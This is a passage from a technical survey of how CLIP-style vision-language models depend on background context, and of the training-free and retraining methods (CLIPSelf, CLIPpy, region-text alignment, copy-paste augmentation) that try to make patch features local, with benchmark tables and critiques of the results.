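Here $x_i$ is the token entering the layer, $v_j$ is the content that patch $j$ contributes, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $P$ is a fixed projection. The modified layer uses only the patch's own content:

$$y_i = x_i + P\,v_i$$

This needs no new data. A user can still run the original layer to classify whole pictures, so ordinary zero-shot accuracy doesn't change. Related methods keep some attention between patches. *SCLIP* (2023) replaces the last layer's self-attention with a modified form, and *ResCLIP* (2024) adjusts the attention in the last few layers.

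The change affects only the last layer, and $x_i$ has already passed through every earlier one. With the modified layer, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 labels only 29.3% of COCO boxes correctly, less than half its accuracy on crops. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2025) also objects that changes to the last layer inherit a global bias from earlier layers.

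Wu and colleagues tried a more thorough change, letting patches attend only to others in the same window of the picture. This raised accuracy on boxes from 18.2% to 34.7%, without further training, for a ViT-B/16 from EVA-CLIP, another family of CLIP models. Mixing information across patches therefore causes part of the problem. Another cause, as *ATAS* (2025) points out, is that CLIP's training aligns only the class token with text, so even a purely local patch token may not match the right name.

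Researchers disagree about how much mixing between patches to remove. *CorrCLIPv2* (2026) finds that links between patches of different classes act mainly as noise, and reduces them. *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) argues that restricting patches to local information greatly weakens CLIP's ability to use the scene, and restores some global information. Both can be right, since the lake may help CLIP identify a blurred canoe but also lead it to mislabel a clear one.

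*CorrCLIPv2* also retrieves similar features from a large collection of unlabelled pictures to reduce contextual bias. This could dilute the influence of one unusual scene. But if most of the retrieved canoes are on water, it could instead strengthen the association between canoes and water.

### Pairing regions with text

The most direct remedy through training is to repeat CLIP's contrastive training on image regions paired with short descriptions, instead of whole images paired with captions. People can write the descriptions, but this is expensive. RegionCLIP, an early method, takes nouns from captions and matches them automatically with candidate boxes, which produces some wrong pairs. *FG-CLIP* (2025) works on a much larger scale, with 40 million region descriptions.

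*Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary image-caption pairs. From the caption "a dog in a black car waiting for traffic lights", the method extracts "dog", "black car" and "traffic lights". It makes a heatmap for each phrase and uses it to average the patch tokens into a region embedding. Training then moves each region's embedding towards its own phrase and away from the others, so the dog's embedding moves away from "black car". Training on whole images doesn't make this correction, because all three phrases belong to the same image.

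However, the heatmaps come from CLIP itself. As an earlier example showed, the regions behind CLIP's score for "boat" can include the boat's surroundings. Training on such a heatmap would train the encoder to match water patches with "boat". The method gives less weight to phrases that match nothing in the picture, such as "Tuesday", but this doesn't help when a phrase matches the wrong part of the picture.

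Region training can damage ordinary zero-shot classification. Zhao and colleagues say that most earlier methods sacrifice some of CLIP's ability with whole images. Their own method keeps the original image-caption loss alongside the new one, and they report that it maintains the original performance. *FG-CLIP 2* (2025) also reports region-level gains without a loss of ordinary accuracy. It compares its model with other CLIP-type models, so the results show that one model can do both tasks well, but they don't isolate the effect of region training on accuracy.

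### Teaching patches to match crops

CLIPSelf, the method of Wu and colleagues, needs no descriptions at all. It starts with two copies of the same CLIP encoder, a fixed teacher and a student that will change. The method divides each picture into a grid with between one and six rows and columns, chosen at random. The teacher encodes each cell as a separate crop. The student encodes the whole picture, and the method averages its patch tokens within each cell. With $t_k$ as the teacher's embedding of cell $k$ and $s_k$ as the student's average, training minimises

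$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(1-\cos(s_k, t_k)\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of cells. The teacher's embedding of a cell can't include anything outside it, so the student has to remove information from elsewhere or learn to ignore it.

The gains in labelling COCO boxes from patch tokens are large:

| Encoder | Before training | After CLIPSelf |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 29.3% | 67.4% |
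| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 21.4% | 68.9% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-B/16 | 18.2% | 72.1% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.7% | 77.1% |

After training, the ViT-B/16's patch tokens matched their own region 57.1% of the time and the whole picture 28.4%, reversing the earlier pattern. But not all of the gain in accuracy comes from making patches local. When Wu and colleagues trained the EVA-CLIP ViT-B/16 on larger pictures with ordinary whole-picture captions, its accuracy on boxes rose from 18.2% to 52.3%, which is more than half of CLIPSelf's gain.

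CLIPSelf also can't fix the cat-and-car problem, because it trains the student to match the teacher's embeddings of crops. If the teacher's embedding of a crop is closer to "cat" than to "car", the student learns to reproduce that.

When Wu and colleagues used boxes likely to contain objects instead of a grid, EVA-CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on boxes rose from 72.1% to 74.0%, but its accuracy on background areas such as sky or grass fell from 46.8% to 36.8%. That drop matters for segmentation, where "water" is the correct label for the lake. A segmenter should keep the water from influencing the canoe's label while still recognising water.

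CLIPSelf changes all the attention layers, so it can also affect the class token. Its main tests are on regions, and Zhao and colleagues list it among the methods that neglect whole-picture ability. Someone who needs to label both regions and whole pictures could keep the original encoder for whole pictures, but would then have to run two models.

Wu and colleagues also trained the same EVA-CLIP encoder on automatically matched region-text pairs. It reached 71.1% on boxes, compared with 74.0% for CLIPSelf with the same kind of candidate boxes. In detection, CLIPSelf with candidate boxes also scores higher than the ViT-B/16 from *FG-CLIP*, by 37.6 to 35.1 on object categories left out of the detector's training. *FG-CLIP* appears to reverse this ranking because it compares its model with the grid version of CLIPSelf, which scores 33.6.

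### The argument against mixing patches

Later methods try to build better patch features for the student. *DeCLIP* (2025) trains separate features for matching text and for keeping the patches of one object consistent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reconstructing CLIP for Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (2026) that DeCLIP still combines patches that don't belong together, such as those of an object and the sky behind it.

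They support this with a short calculation. Suppose the target for a region depends only on that region's own features, apart from noise. If the student also gives weight $S_j$ to an unrelated patch $j$, its expected squared error increases by

$$\Delta L = \sum_{j} S_j^2\, E\|P v_j\|^2$$

where the sum runs over the unrelated patches. For example, a weight of 0.3 on a lake patch whose projected features have an average squared length of 1 adds 0.09 to the error. Their method therefore combines information from different layers and attention heads, but not from different patches, when it builds the features.

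The conclusion depends on the lake being unrelated to the canoe, because the formula leaves out any correlation between their features. In real pictures the two are often correlated, so the lake can help predict what the canoe's features should be. The calculation shows that irrelevant patches are harmful, but it doesn't show that all context is harmful.

Liu and colleagues report that, with a ViT-B/16, their method beats DeCLIP by 4.5 points on new categories in COCO and by 2.2 on rare categories in LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories. Like most results in this field, these are average benchmark scores, which do not measure reliance on background separately. A detector can score higher because it draws better boxes, recognises small objects or distinguishes similar classes. It could even score higher by relying more on context, since most benchmark pictures show objects in their usual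 places. Testing the retrained encoders on the same objects in usual and unusual scenes would show whether local patch features make labels less dependent on background.

The gains can also shrink inside a complete system. ODISE is a segmenter that combines CLIP's scores with its own. When Wu and colleagues replaced its CLIP encoder with one trained by CLIPSelf, segmentation quality on COCO rose from 27.6 to 35.1 using CLIP's scores alone, but only from 45.3 to 45.7 using both sets of scores.

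### Grouping patches during training

An older approach changes how CLIP combines patches in the first place. In 2022, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* introduced CLIPpy, which replaces the class token with max pooling. For each feature $d$, the image embedding takes the largest value found in any patch:

$$z_d = \max_i x_{i,d}$$

During training, the correction for each feature then goes only to the patch with the largest value for that feature. The researchers suggest that when many captions mention birds in different places, the simplest solution is to make the bird's own patches respond to "bird". They also start with a pretrained text encoder and an image encoder trained without labels, which already tends to group similar patches. The contrastive training itself uses only images and captions.

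On Waterbirds, CLIPpy depends far less on the scene than the researchers' own CLIP model:

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| CLIPpy | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

CLIPpy's accuracy on waterbirds drops by 2.0 points when the background changes from water to land, while CLIP's drops by 32.1. CLIPpy's ordinary zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is only slightly lower than CLIP's, at 60.3% compared with 61.4%, when both are trained on the same 134 million pairs.

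This is the strongest result for any retraining method discussed here, but it depends partly on the paper's procedure of labelling each location separately. The procedure works well for CLIPpy because its patch features are local, unlike CLIP's. CLIPpy's pooled embedding might depend more on the scene, because max pooling can take some features from the bird and others from the lake.

In a version trained on 12 million pairs, starting from an encoder trained on ImageNet labels raised ImageNet accuracy from 42.3% to 53.3% but lowered the segmentation score on Pascal VOC, a standard test, from 50.8 to 22.5. Higher classification accuracy therefore doesn't imply better separation of object and background.

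### Fine-tuning on unusual combinations

Instead of making patches local, one can fine-tune the model so that background no longer predicts the class. One way is to change the loss. If the training pictures fall into groups $g$, such as waterbirds on land, the model can minimise the average loss of whichever group is worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g\; E[\ell_\theta \mid g]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 0.1 on the 95% of pictures with usual backgrounds and 2.0 on the rest. The average loss is only 0.195, and ordinary training, which minimizes that average, gives little weight to the unusual pictures. Training that minimizes the worst-group loss focuses on the 2.0 instead, but it needs class labels and usually background labels. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reports that the best supervised methods still lose 4 to 8 points on Waterbirds when the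 background changes.

Fine-tuning on a fixed list of classes can reduce accuracy on classes outside the list. Wu and colleagues trained a detector on 48 COCO categories. With CLIP's encoder frozen, it scored 54.2 on those categories and 33.6 on new ones. Fine-tuning the encoder at a tenth of the normal learning rate raised the first score to 58.6 but lowered the second to 21.8. A method that trains against spurious cues on only a few classes runs the same risk, though this experiment didn't test one.

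Another way is to create training pictures that break the usual pattern. Gairola and colleagues paste objects into COCO photographs, favouring those that rarely appear together with the largest object already there. They measure how well two objects go together with normalised PMI, which divides PMI by $-\log p(x,z)$ so that it runs from −1 to 1. For a picture whose largest object is $a$, the probability of pasting object $j$ is proportional to

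$$\exp\left(3.5\times\frac{1-\text{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}\right)$$

The method is therefore about four times as likely to choose a companion with a value of −0.3 as one with a value of 0.5. Near the end of training, it also adds some generated pictures of unusual combinations. The method needs labelled boxes and cut-out objects.

They tested three kinds of model on generated scenes and on COCO photographs that show objects alongside other objects they usually or rarely appear with. Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector trained on pairs of regions and text, Co-DINO is a detector with a fixed list of classes, and DINOv3 is an image encoder trained without captions. The models' scores combine correct and missed objects in different ways, so they can be compared only within a model.

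| Model and training | Photographs, usual companions | Photographs, unusual companions | Gap | Gap on generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, no fine-tuning | 57.7 | 51.4 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Grounding DINO, ordinary pasting | 59.7 | 54.1 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| Grounding DINO, unusual pasting | 59.7 | 53.7 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Co-DINO, standard training | 53.2 | 44.0 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Co-DINO, unusual pasting | 52.1 | 43.3 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
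| DINOv3, standard training | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| DINOv3, unusual pasting | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 | −0.8 |

The gaps nearly vanish on generated scenes but barely change for the two detectors on real photographs. The same process generated the training pictures and the test scenes, though no picture appeared in both sets. Qu and Xie's fine-tuning of CLIP on pasted objects had the same limitation. For Grounding DINO, ordinary pasting did slightly better than the special method on unusual photographs.

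Gairola and colleagues did not retrain CLIP, because its associations come from training on web-scale data. They tested only on COCO's 80 categories, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning harmed Grounding DINO's recognition of other category names.

### Detection in unusual company

The generated scenes help separate the effect of neighbouring objects from that of the setting. Co-DINO scored 2.9 points lower in unusual settings when the main object had no neighbours, so that only the background varied, and 8.3 points lower when it had two. CLIP's drop in unusual settings also grew with the number of neighbours. In an earlier version of the test, people named 98.3% of the main objects shown alone and 97.3% of those shown beside objects that never accompany them in COCO, while DINOv3 with standard training named 98.0% and 67.0%.

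Co-DINO did not depend more on context when the main object was small. With one companion, the gap was 3.5 points for the standard scenes and 2.2 points for scenes in which the main object's box covered at most 4% of the picture. COVAR suggested that CLIP does depend more on context when objects are small, but Co-DINO learned from labelled boxes, which may have taught it to use the details of small objects. The generated scenes are also unusually clear, because each was kept only if SAM 3 found every requested object.

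Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, found that an unusual scene often makes a detector miss the object. They took 1,079 COCO photographs with one labelled object each and replaced the backgrounds with scenes from Places. Across five detectors with fixed class lists, missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. Unlike zero-shot CLIP, which has to choose one of the listed names, a detector can leave an object out, so a test that counts only wrong labels would miss much of the effect of context on detection.

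False detections may have fallen partly because the new scenes contained no other detectable objects. But Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same tendency to miss objects in unedited COCO photographs. Detection was best when the scene fitted the object moderately well, and worse when the fit, measured by NPMI, was very poor or very close.

They also trained detectors on pictures with altered contexts. Every version did better on both altered and ordinary test pictures than the same detector trained only on the original dataset.
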